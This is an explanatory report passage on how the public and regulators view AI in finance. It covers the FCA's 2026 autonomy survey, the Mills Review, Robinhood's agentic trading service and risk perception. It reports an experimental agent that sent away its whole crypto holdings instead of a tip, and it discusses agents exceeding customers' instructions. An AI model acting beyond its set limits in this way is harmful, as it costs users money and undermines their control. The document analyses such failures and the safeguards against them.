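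A human reviewer who reads one file at a time would not see the pattern. Reviewers may also follow a biased system as readily as a neutral one, as they did in the European Commission's experiment.

Lenders are better placed to find group-wide errors, because they can compare predictions with repayments across thousands of loans. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. They found that lenders covered by discrimination law had dedicated teams and formal procedures for testing models. Staff checked whether variables could stand in for race or sex, and tested the riskiest models for disparate impact. Methods varied widely between firms. Firms did this work mainly because regulators routinely inspected them, whether or not anyone had complained.

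US federal regulators have since weakened that pressure. In April 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) declared that the 1974 Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most from individuals, but adopted the rule as proposed. It argued that the Act's wording refers to discrimination against applicants, not to the effects of neutral policies. Opponents of the rule can point to congressional reports from the 1970s that supported looking at effects, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act to cover them.

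The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, but the Fair Housing Act covers housing loans, not ordinary credit cards. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that civil rights and community development groups challenged the rule in Massachusetts on 29 October, in one of at least two lawsuits against it. A federal regulator applying the new rule could require a lender to explain why it refused an Apple Card application. But unless a lawsuit succeeds, the regulator would have little basis for acting against a model that unintentionally overestimates women's risk.

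## The UK regulator's 2026 survey on letting AI act

Bank customers may soon be able to choose how much of their money AI handles. In April 2026 the FCA, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, had the consultancy Yonder ask 5,026 people how much they would let AI do with their money. All had an everyday bank account, as 98% of UK adults do. Quotas matched the sample to the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability, but the survey used an online panel, which may still miss people who rarely go online.

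### One service at three levels of autonomy

Each person considered one of five services, so about 1,000 people answered questions on each. In the insurance service, for example, the first version of the AI reviewed the customer's policies and pointed out any that cost too much or no longer suited the customer. The second could also renew or switch a policy if the customer approved each change. The third could make these changes without approval, following instructions such as to keep costs down while maintaining a set level of cover, and told the customer afterwards.

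The table shows how many people would definitely or probably use each version if it were available now.

| Service | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
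| All services | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Willingness fell by 6 percentage points when the AI could act with permission, and by another 10 when it no longer had to ask. People therefore seem to object more to losing the chance to say no than to AI carrying out a task. People in the forecasting experiments were also much more willing to use an algorithm if they had some say in the result.

Many people may see little need for the money-moving service. Yonder/FCA link the low interest in it to the AI's direct control over people's accounts, but only 24% wanted even the first version, which had no such control and only warned customers about problems, such as not having enough to pay a bill. Insurance had a more obvious benefit. People who expected its first version to save them money outnumbered those who expected it to cost them money by 42 percentage points, compared with 32 points across all services.

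Only 4% of respondents said they would definitely use autonomous AI, and 16% said they probably would. Another 41% said they definitely would not, compared with 26% for AI that only made recommendations. The FCA cited the combined 20%, equivalent to 11 million adults, as evidence of "consumer appetite", though by the same calculation only about 2 million would definitely use it.

Everyone saw the versions in rising order of autonomy, so the contrast between them may have exaggerated the fall in acceptance. The order could also have made the fall smaller, if people who had said yes twice felt inclined to say yes again. Showing each version to a separate, randomly chosen group would avoid both effects. The order didn't affect the 36% for recommendations, because people saw that version first.

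Answers to another question suggest that the 20% is not very firm. AI that switches accounts or moves money needs access to the customer's finances, but only 13% of respondents would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% would not. Some may have felt more comfortable with a specific service than with "an AI" in general. Others may not have considered that the service would need this access.

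About 16% of respondents used AI for a personal finance task, mostly to explain or summarise information. Of those, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which is roughly 2% of everyone surveyed.

### What people want from AI that acts alone

Respondents also said how they thought each version would affect them, such as whether it would save them time or take up more. The researchers used a statistical method called key driver analysis to estimate how strongly each expected effect was linked to willingness to use the service. The method divides 100% of importance among the eight effects, so each would get 12.5% if all mattered equally.

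The last two columns of the table show the share of people who expected a benefit minus the share who expected the corresponding drawback. A negative number means more people expected the drawback than the benefit.

| Expected effect | Importance when AI recommends | Importance when AI acts alone | Net benefit when AI recommends | Net benefit when AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 16.0% | 11.6% | +25 | +14 |
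| Less stress about money | 13.5% | 15.0% | +10 | −13 |
| Saves money | 13.3% | 12.0% | +32 | +12 |
| Better decisions | 13.2% | 12.2% | +29 | +3 |
| Makes managing money easier | 12.8% | 10.5% | +31 | +6 |
| More knowledge about own finances | 11.8% | 11.7% | +21 | −8 |
| Fewer mistakes | 10.1% | 13.7% | +20 | −13 |
| Less risk from scams and fraud | 9.4% | 13.5% | −6 | −19 |

Saving time was the most important effect to people when AI made recommendations or acted with permission, but it ranked seventh when AI acted alone. The top three effects when AI acted alone were less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from scams, which were also the ones people were most pessimistic about. A firm that advertises how much time its AI agent saves would be telling many people what they already believe, without addressing their doubts about errors and fraud.

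The change in ranking looks larger than the change in the numbers. The importance of saving time fell by less than 5 percentage points, and all eight effects stayed between 9% and 16%. Yonder/FCA give no margins of error for these estimates, so some effects with neighbouring ranks may not really differ in importance. The analysis also can't show that a belief about stress or scams caused anyone's decision. People who liked the idea of the service may have rated all its effects more generously.

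### Worries, and what would ease them

The researchers also listed twelve possible consequences of more AI in financial services and asked people to rate their concern about each on a seven-point scale. The figures below count ratings from 5 to 7.

- misuse of personal or financial data: 68%
- having no protection if something goes wrong: 67%
- too much power for a few large companies: 65%
- being hacked: 63%
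- recommendations that benefit companies instead of the customer: 63%
- more fraud or scams: 62%
- mistakes that cost the customer money: 62%
- being unable to discuss their needs with a real person: 59%
- losing control over their money: 59%
- losing the ability to make financial decisions unaided: 57%
- finding it harder to understand how decisions are made: 55%
- bias and unfair treatment because of the customer's background: 42%

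Most of these shares are close together. People may call almost any bad outcome concerning when a researcher names it, so the list is better evidence of general unease than of how people rank the outcomes. Bias is the exception, at 13 points below the next item. People may think it is unlikely or expect it to happen to someone else, so the lower share doesn't show that they consider it acceptable.

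The survey asked people to choose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. The most common choices were clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%), followed by being able to opt out or speak to a human at any point (22%). Only 9% chose saving a significant amount of time, which fits the low importance of saving time in people's views on autonomous AI.

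Another 24% chose none of the twelve suggestions. They tended to be older, have lower incomes and use AI less often. Yonder/FCA describe them as people who say nothing would encourage them, but the published results label the answer "None of the above", so some may have wanted something that was not listed.

People can turn AI down for reasons unrelated to AI itself. When people chose their main barriers to using it, 59% picked distrust of what it would do with their data, and 42% said they could manage their finances without outside help. Someone in the second group might refuse a human adviser for the same reason, in which case refusing AI would not be a sign of algorithm aversion.

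### Protection that people wrongly think they have

People want protection, but many don't know when they have it. The researchers asked what people could do if things went wrong after they asked a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for advice about investment options. Two of the possible answers were that the provider must consider a complaint fairly and decide how to put things right, and that the user could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Both are false, because these tools fall outside the rules for financial advice.

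| Answer | Everyone | AI users | People who use AI for finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route exists (correct) | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |
| One or both routes exist (wrong) | 21% | 24% | 41% |

People who used AI for their finances were no more likely than average to know the right answer. They were half as likely to say they didn't know, and about twice as likely to believe in a protection that doesn't exist.

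Believing that protection exists may make people more willing to use a chatbot for financial advice, or using one may make it seem like a regulated service. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, some people's acceptance may depend on the mistaken belief that they are protected, and they might use chatbots less if they knew they weren't.

The mistake is understandable because the same advice can come with or without recourse, depending on who provides it. A customer who got it from an authorised bank's AI system could complain to the bank and then go to the ombudsman. In focus groups that Mills describes, many participants assumed that safeguards for AI were already in place, though they knew little about where regulation applied.

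### Who was most willing

Financially vulnerable people were more willing than average to use AI at every level of autonomy.

| Group | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Financially vulnerable | 46% | 35% | 28% |
| Income under £15,000 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Income of £100,000 or more | 48% | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 25–34 | 48% | 37% | 30% |
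| Aged 75 or over | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| People who have used AI | 48% | 40% | 28% |

People with the lowest incomes were less willing than average to let AI act, so financial vulnerability is evidently not the same as having a low income. Someone who struggles to keep up with repayments may have more to gain from AI that catches a missed bill, but may also have less money to fall back on if it pays the wrong one. These are simple comparisons, so differences in age or experience with AI could explain part of the gap.

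Respondents who had used AI were much more willing to use autonomous AI. The figures for all respondents and for AI users imply that fewer than one in ten of the others would use it. Yonder/FCA suggest that willingness could rise as more people become familiar with AI. But people who already liked the idea of AI were probably the first to try it, so those who start later may not become as willing.

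Among people who used AI at least monthly, survey answers differed greatly between those who trusted it to admit when it did not know something or to avoid misleading them and those who did not.

| | Trusting users | Critical users |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably or definitely use autonomous AI | 51% | 21% |
| Worried about losing control of their money | 42% | 57% |
| Thought they could complain about bad AI advice | 39% | 18% |

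The people most willing to let AI act alone were therefore often those with the least accurate understanding of its faults and their own rights, so their high acceptance is not evidence that their trust matches how reliable AI is. They may still check what it tells them. Among people who had used AI to choose a financial product, 62% to 80% compared its advice with other information, depending on the product, and only 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion.

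### Why surveys give different answers

Other surveys from 2026, including ones for the bank TD, the financial data company Plaid, the card network Visa and the consultancy EY, put acceptance of autonomous AI between 18% and 44%. This range doesn't necessarily show disagreement about the same thing, because the FCA's survey alone can produce a wider one, depending on the question and whose answers are counted.

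| Question | Whose answers count | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Would you give an AI real-time access to your financial data? | Everyone | 13% |
| Would you let AI move money alone within set goals? | Everyone asked about this service | 16% |
| Would you use AI that acts alone, across all five services? | Everyone | 20% |
| The same question | People who have used AI | 28% |
| Would you use AI that acts with permission each time? | People who have used AI | 40% |
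| Would you use AI that acts alone? | Regular users who trust AI not to mislead them or to admit ignorance | 51% |

The wording affects how much control people think they are giving up. An "AI agent" could need approval for every payment or for none, and a question that mentions spending limits or a refund will sound safer than one that doesn't. In its descriptions, the FCA said the customer would set the rules, but it didn't say who would provide the AI or pay for its mistakes. American borrowers surveyed by PwC also gave very different answers about AI in loan approval when the wording changed.

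Acceptance also depends on the task. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reports on a survey of 2,299 American adults that covered 54 personal uses of AI. Most people were open to agents for shopping, but PYMNTS says they drew firm boundaries where financial trust was involved.

Samples also differ. In the UK, the share of people willing to accept autonomous AI was 8 points higher among AI users than among the general public, so a survey limited to people who bank by app or already use AI would probably report more acceptance than one of all adults. Differences between countries could also affect the results.

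Survey sponsors choose the questions and the headline results. A bank, payments company or consultancy may gain business if more people let AI handle their money, so it has a reason to emphasise public interest in doing so. The FCA doesn't sell AI services, but it has a duty to support growth as well as to protect consumers. Its announcement led with the 20% who would use autonomous AI rather than the 68% who probably or definitely would not.

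None of these surveys measures what people do when they are asked to give a real product access to their account. Robinhood's agents offer a first chance to observe this.

### What the Mills Review recommended

The FCA commissioned the survey for the review by Mills, which it published in July 2026. The review also drew on eight focus groups and 140 written submissions. It made seven recommendations to the regulator:

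1. Review whether the rules should cover general-purpose chatbots that influence financial decisions, within three to six months.
2. Coordinate more closely with other regulators in the UK and abroad, including on incidents that affect many firms at once.
3. Monitor how much autonomy firms give AI, and clarify how existing rules apply as it increases.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess new models before firms depend on them.
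5. Lead work on a framework for AI agents that act for customers, covering identity, permission and liability.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision to spot problems across many firms.
7. Explore a free, public-interest AI service offering reliable financial information and guidance.

Mills's fifth recommendation reflects the public's wish for control most clearly. It would require an agent to have a mandate that others can check, stating what the agent may do, the limits on its actions and how the customer can withdraw permission. For example, a customer might let an agent move up to £200 a month into savings and cancel that permission at any time. Firms would also have to keep evidence of what agents did and be able to step in when one exceeded its limits.

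The recourse finding supports the first recommendation. If people use a chatbot as they would a financial adviser and wrongly expect the same protection, the regulator has a reason to ask whether the chatbot's provider should face similar rules. The seventh recommendation addresses the risk that the best AI tools will cost money and favour the companies behind them.

Mills puts a similar limit on the regulator's own AI, which could prepare supervisory actions but would need a human to approve them. In the survey, more people accepted this arrangement for their own money than accepted AI that acted alone.

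The review is more optimistic about demand than the survey justifies. Mills writes that one in five adults are open to AI making decisions for them and that demand is strongest for complex or high-stakes choices, particularly debt advice, pensions and investments. The second claim is based on how people already use AI, which is mainly to get information and suggestions. When people considered AI that could act, insurance was the most popular of the five services, and saving and investing came fourth.

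The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the Mills Review proposes neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. Mills considers the existing framework sound, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Financial firms and their lawyers broadly welcomed the review. But Greg Davies of the behavioural finance firm Oxford Risk warned in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the gap in access to advice.

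### What the regulator has done since

In October, the FCA took up the fifth recommendation. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the framework will cover how to identify agents, what authority customers can give them, who is accountable and how agents carry out transactions. The FCA also adopted the idea behind the sixth recommendation. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA plans to automate more of its supervisory work and intervene sooner when it finds potential problems.

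On 24 November, the regulator published its expectations for companies that want to offer AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company built it. Firms should also prepare to deal with customers' agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Before accepting an agent's payment instructions, firms should consider what liabilities they would take on.

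Technology companies may need authorisation too if their agents give financial advice, arrange credit or make payments. Calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. The FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back these with safeguards. It also plans a policy workshop on agents with firms and technology providers.

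The regulator followed this with the examples of good and poor practice it had promised in July. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the regulator had said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

These steps address the public's wish for control more fully than its wish for protection. A disclaimer may correct the belief that chatbot users can go to the ombudsman, but it doesn't give them that right. Some users could gain it if their chatbot's provider had to become authorised. That depends partly on Parliament, which sets the limits of what the FCA regulates.

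## Robinhood lets customers' AI agents trade

On 27 May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares with real money. Customers had to open an account for the agent and decide how much money to put in, whereas people in the FCA's survey a month earlier only had to say whether they would use AI that acted alone.

### How the service works

At launch, customers had to use an agent from another company, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how to set one up.

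1. The customer adds a Robinhood link to the agent's settings. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems operate other companies' services.
2. The customer logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer and opens a separate account for the agent.
3. The customer moves money into that account.
4. The customer gives the agent instructions in ordinary language, such as to keep 20% of the account in one company and 80% in another.
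5. The agent looks up prices and places orders, and Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade.
6. The customer can disconnect the agent at any time.

In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) also introduced a credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit on a virtual card and chooses whether to approve each purchase. For example, the agent can then buy a pair of trainers once the price drops below $300.

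According to MarketBeat's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading*, finance chief Shiv Verma said the trading service was at first aimed at developers and people who already used AI heavily. That changed on 29 September, when Robinhood announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

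### What customers can control

The service offers most of the controls that people asked for in surveys and experiments, but each has a gap.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Limits the money the agent can trade | The agent can read data from all the customer's Robinhood accounts |
| Approval of trades | Lets the customer refuse an order | The customer can let the agent trade without asking |
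| Notice of each trade | Shows the customer what the agent did | The trade has already happened |
| Disconnection | Stops the agent from placing new orders | Earlier trades still stand |

The separate account is the strongest control because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. A customer who puts in $1,000 and buys shares without borrowing can lose no more than $1,000 through the agent's trades. The account protects privacy less, because the agent can still see account numbers, holdings and past orders across the customer's other accounts. Once that data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply.

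Approvals are on by default for Robinhood's in-app agents, according to the product page *Put institutional power to work*. Customers who use an outside agent can ask it to show them each order first, but in November Robinhood was still introducing its own approval setting for these agents, according to the comparison website Finder. Customers without that setting seem to depend on the agent to follow their request.

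Disconnecting an agent may also come too late to stop a trade. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app version before its release, warned that switching off the agent would not cancel orders it had already submitted. It also said testers could schedule tasks to run as often as once a minute.

At that speed, a small ambiguity in an instruction could cost a customer money. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose the price drops 3% in the morning and stays there. An agent that reads the instruction as one purchase a day spends $100, while one that checks the price every minute and buys each time spends $1,000 in ten minutes. If the share then falls another 10%, the customer loses $100 instead of $10. The customer would get a notice of the first purchase, but would have to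 be looking at their phone to stop the rest.

### Who pays for a mistake

Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place. It says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. If a trade or payment looks wrong, its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute. The announcement does not promise a refund if the agent did not follow the customer's instructions.

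Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) explains that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, the usual protection for American investors, covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer never intended.

Credit card customers may have a better claim, because US law limits what they owe for unauthorised charges to $50. But a customer who gave the agent permission to use the card may find it hard to argue that a foolish purchase was unauthorised. Finovate, a financial technology publication, notes that no established rules cover liability or disputes when an agent acts outside a user's intent.

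Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced AI trading tools for ordinary customers in 2026. Finder reviewed the disclosures of these four companies and Robinhood, and found that each company puts the risk of investment decisions on the customer, so customers could not easily avoid this by choosing another company. The table compares three of the five.

| Service | How the AI takes part | What the customer is responsible for |
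|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Outside agents, or agents in its app, trade in a separate account | All risk from the agent's orders |
| Public | Agents run inside its app after the customer approves each one | Judging whether the strategy is suitable and checking the instructions |
| SoFi (Composer) | Software follows fixed rules that AI can help to write | The final decision on every trade, and any departure from the rules |

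Webull, like Robinhood, lets customers connect outside agents. These agents can also trade futures and event contracts, which pay out based on the outcome of real-world events.

These services differ more in the mistakes they allow than in who bears the losses. With SoFi's tool, a customer can read the rules before they run and might notice that one would buy the same share every minute. With an agent that interprets instructions as it goes, the customer may discover the same misunderstanding only in the list of completed trades. SoFi's rules can still be bad, and reading them takes some knowledge of investing.

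### How many customers have signed up

Sign-ups have grown quickly from a very small base. The technology news site The Information reports that Robinhood had about 27.7 million customers in the summer, and the table is based on the assumption that this number stayed the same.

| When in 2026 | Agent accounts | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 | 0.3% |
| Late September | More than 150,000 | 0.5% |
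| By November | About 200,000 | 0.7% |

The September figure comes from Robinhood (2026), and Finder attributes the latest one to the company too.

In October, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that the agent accounts held more than $250 million. According to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Tenev stressed that every account starts empty, so customers must choose to move money in. Robinhood held almost $400 billion for its customers in total, so agents controlled about 0.06% of it.

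The 200,000 agent accounts hold $250 million, an average of about $1,250 each. Robinhood customers overall have an average of more than $14,000. Balances vary widely around both averages, and some agent accounts may be empty.

Robinhood also has a robo-advisor, which is a better comparison because its users are customers of the same company. According to The Information, the robo-advisor had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April, about a year after it opened. That is about $5,600 per customer, more than four times the average in an agent account. People may trust a robo-advisor with more money because its method is steadier. They may also have had longer to add money, or use the robo-advisor for long-term savings and the agent for short-term trading.

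In July, many customers with agent accounts were still trying them out. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others compared an agent's results with their own or had several agents compete. By November, trades in the accounts had totaled more than $1.6 billion, over six times the money the accounts held in October. Some customers were therefore letting agents trade heavily, although options can make such a total exceed the amount people paid.

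### What small experiments show about acceptance

The 0.7% uptake measures actual use, while the much higher figure of 20% is the share of UK adults who said they would use AI that acts alone. Robinhood gave customers access gradually, and The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers had to wait for an email before they could join. Many had not received an offer by July, and those who had still needed a desktop computer and an outside agent. Low use partly reflects these barriers, as it did with Wealthfront's old $5,000 minimum.

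Opening an account is also weaker evidence of delegation than it sounds, because customers can use the account only for research or choose to approve every trade. The number of accounts in which agents trade without approval would be a better measure.

The people who joined were probably keener than the general public. The Miami Herald describes Robinhood's median customer as 36 years old, educated and comfortable with technology, and the early agent users were a selected group even among these customers. Younger adults and AI users were also keener in the UK survey. Success with Robinhood's early users would therefore not show that retired savers want the same service or could supervise it.

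Putting a small sum into an untested system is a sensible way to begin. But trust becomes calibrated only if customers then add or withdraw money in response to good evidence, and a race between a person and an agent provides very little. Suppose an agent's expected return is 2 percentage points a year higher than its owner's, but luck typically moves the gap between their yearly returns by 15 points. After three months, the agent's expected lead is 0.5 points, while luck typically moves the gap by about 7.5 points. The agent would be ahead about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good.

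For the agent's lead to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck, the race would have to last

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 15}{2}\right)^2 = 225 \text{ years}$$

Customers who judge agents by a few months of returns will therefore trust many of them too much or too little, as participants did in the artificial stock market at the University of Pisa. Customers would learn more by checking whether the agent followed its instructions, because a single trade can show that it didn't.

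The in-app version makes this more important because it is available to people who could not or would not have connected an agent themselves. Turning approvals on by default should protect customers who never change their settings, but it may help little if they get used to tapping "approve". Robinhood also plans to let agents trade continuously or on a schedule, which would make it awkward to supervise each trade.

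### An AI agent gives away its holdings

Three months before Robinhood's launch, a widely reported error showed how badly an agent could misjudge a payment. On 22 February 2026, an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X, but sent everything it had, which it said was worth about $250,000. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier, told it to "make no mistakes" and given it $50,000.

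The agent was not connected to a brokerage account, and no customer lost savings. It also lacked the most important controls. Telling an agent to avoid mistakes does not prevent them, but a limit of $500 per payment would have stopped this transfer regardless of the agent's reasoning. A person who had to approve the transfer and read the amount would also have stopped it.

A separate account alone would not have helped, because the agent emptied the account it was using. Robinhood customers' agents cannot transfer cryptocurrency to other people, according to Finder. But an agent could still make a similar mistake by putting a customer's whole agent account into one company's stock. The customer could then sell the stock, perhaps at a loss, whereas a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

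It is hard to tell whether the case made people more reluctant to use agents. Robinhood's sign-ups rose throughout the summer, but the service did not exist in February, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. People may have blamed an experimental bot or its builder without thinking worse of a broker's product. A news story about somebody else's cryptocurrency may also affect people less than the errors that participants in the forecasting experiments saw for themselves.

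It is equally unclear whether the case affected product design. Robinhood's limits would reduce the damage from a similar error, but the company had good reason to include them anyway, and its launch announcement does not mention the case. Robinhood may have turned approvals on by default in September more because the new audience was less technical than because of the case.

### How US officials responded

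On 23 June, less than a month after the launch, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and investment advisers. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

Several of the questions were about the gap in responsibility. The members asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding and order size, trade approvals, transaction records or a dispute process. In a statement on the letter, the members accepted that agents might help investors make faster and better-informed decisions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman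 Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

The answer to the first question depends largely on who makes the investment decision. Under US rules, a broker must act in a customer's best interest when it recommends an investment, but has lighter duties when the customer decides alone. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, even when an agent places the order. Robinhood's robo-advisor works under different rules, because a registered investment adviser runs it and owes clients a duty of loyalty and care. Two Robinhood customers could therefore have software buy the same fund for them but have quite different protection.

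Robinhood's position is easier to defend for outside agents, which customers choose and set up themselves. But for the in-app version, Robinhood selects the models and supplies the tools. In its agreement with employee testers, the company called the agent a "first-party experience" powered by another company's model. Yet the in-app version's product page has much the same disclaimer about third-party agents as the original service. A regulator could reasonably expect Robinhood to supervise a product it assembled, even if the company cannot predict every answer the model gives.

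The members also urged the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal about conflicts of interest when brokers use technology to influence investors. The SEC withdrew that proposal in 2025. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for customers' orders, so it generally earns more when customers or their agents trade more. This conflict would be more serious if a broker designed its agents to trade often, and Robinhood has more influence over how often the in-app version trades than over how often outside agents do.

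The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises American brokers, had already listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 oversight report. The Decoder reports that FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed what a user intended, reveal sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA advised brokers to build safeguards, track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them.

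This advice fits agents that a broker runs better than agents that a customer brings. If Robinhood does not monitor an outside agent's reasoning, it can still record the agent's orders and block unusual ones, but it may not know what the customer asked for until there is a dispute. In November, Finder said the rules for agentic trading were still being written. The FCA has said that UK firms are responsible for AI built by other companies, but that leaves it unclear whether they are also responsible for agents that customers choose themselves.

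### Early access or supervision first

Supporters of early access can point out that the losses are limited and the customers chose to take part. An adult can already lawfully put $1,250 into a single risky share, and letting an agent choose the share can hardly cause much more harm. Without official access, people might also give agents their passwords or use unofficial connections, with no separate account and no record of what the agent did. Small-scale use can reveal faults before millions of people depend on the service.

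However, customers decide how much money to put in the separate account, and nothing in its design keeps that amount small. Someone who has had three lucky months could move in most of their savings. Those who favour supervision first can also argue that early users' experience is a poor guide to how others would fare, because early users are more likely to notice quickly when an agent misreads an instruction and to understand what went wrong.

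Individual limits also cannot prevent harm from many agents making the same trades. The House members worried that agents trained on similar data could trade alike and add to market swings. At present, $250 million is tiny in a stock market that trades hundreds of billions of dollars a day. But another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. If 10,000 customers gave that instruction with $1,250 each, and their agents chose the same few companies, the agents would try to buy $12.5 million of shares that may normally trade in much smaller amounts. Prices could jump before most of the orders went through, and fall again when the agents sold.

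The two sides disagree more about when the service should expand than about the service as it is now. Current use is small enough to justify access with firm limits, provided customers understand who bears the losses. The case for requiring supervision first becomes stronger as agents trade riskier products, act without approval and are used by less experienced people. A regulator could, for example, let a broker raise the maximum deposit only after the broker has shown how often agents depart from their instructions.

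Robinhood could also divide the cost of mistakes. Customers would bear the loss when an agent followed a clear instruction and the investment fell, as they do when they trade for themselves. The broker or AI company would pay when the agent broke a clear instruction, such as a limit of $100 per purchase. Robinhood already says its staff can compare the request with the result, so it has some of the evidence needed.

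Such a promise might be cheap while the accounts are small. Suppose that each year 1% of 200,000 accounts had a trade that broke the customer's instructions, at an average cost of $250. Refunds would come to $500,000, or $2.50 per account. Vague instructions would cause disputes, and some customers might claim that a losing trade was a misunderstanding. A fault that affected every agent using the same model on the same day would cost far more, and a broker could not use the 1% average to plan for it.

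## Whether public worries match the measured risks

Figures on how often AI agents break their instructions and how much customers lose would show whether people worry too much or too little about AI and their money. Robinhood would need the same figures to work out the cost of refunding agents' mistakes. For most worries, there is good evidence about human advisers or fraud in general, but much less about AI.

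### What a match would look like

If worry matched risk, people would worry more about losses that are more likely or larger. Suppose a payment error has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing a saver £5,000. Her expected loss is £5 a year. If she also owns a fund that charges 1 percentage point too much on £50,000, she loses £500 every year. She has good reason to treat the payment error as worse than losing £5 a year, because suddenly losing £5,000 could leave her unable to pay her rent. But the fund is still likely to cost her far more, even though it is much less alarming.

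Worry should also differ between systems that differ in safety, and take account of what the person would otherwise do:

$$\text{added risk} = p_{\text{AI}} \times L_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{other}} \times L_{\text{other}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a loss and *L* is its average size, first with AI and then with the alternative, such as a human adviser. A negative result means AI is safer on average, even if it sometimes loses money.

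The FCA's 2026 survey allows only a rough test of whether public worries match the measured risks. The FCA asked people how concerned they were about AI tools in financial services, but not how likely or large they thought the losses would be. It also didn't ask them to rate human advisers on the same list of harms.

People who had used AI trusted it more for some tasks than for others. According to Yonder/FCA, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information and 21% to handle personal information responsibly. This roughly fits the evidence that chatbots explain general principles well but make mistakes on details.

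### Why some risks feel larger than others

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed research on how people judge hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and cars. Two groups of features explained much of how people rated them. The first, dread, includes a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second is how unknown the risk seems, which is greater when a hazard is new, people can't observe it, or its harm is delayed.

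Ordinary people's risk ratings were more strongly linked to dread, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In one study of 30 activities and technologies, American students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays 7th, well above where either of the other groups placed them.

Slovic saw some merit in the public's view of risk. Expected deaths leave out whether people chose a risk and whether those who bear it also benefit, and both can matter. He also described how a small accident can cause great alarm if people see it as a sign of worse to come. No customer lost savings when the agent gave away its cryptocurrency in February 2026, but people could reasonably have taken the incident as a warning about what agents might do with their own savings.

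An AI agent that moves money has several of these features. It is new, its workings are hidden, and it may act while the customer is asleep. A high fund fee has almost none of them, because it is familiar and is taken in small, regular amounts. We might therefore expect people to worry too much about agents and too little about fees. This inference rests on research mostly about physical dangers, and the FCA's survey did not test it.

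### Fraud and stolen data

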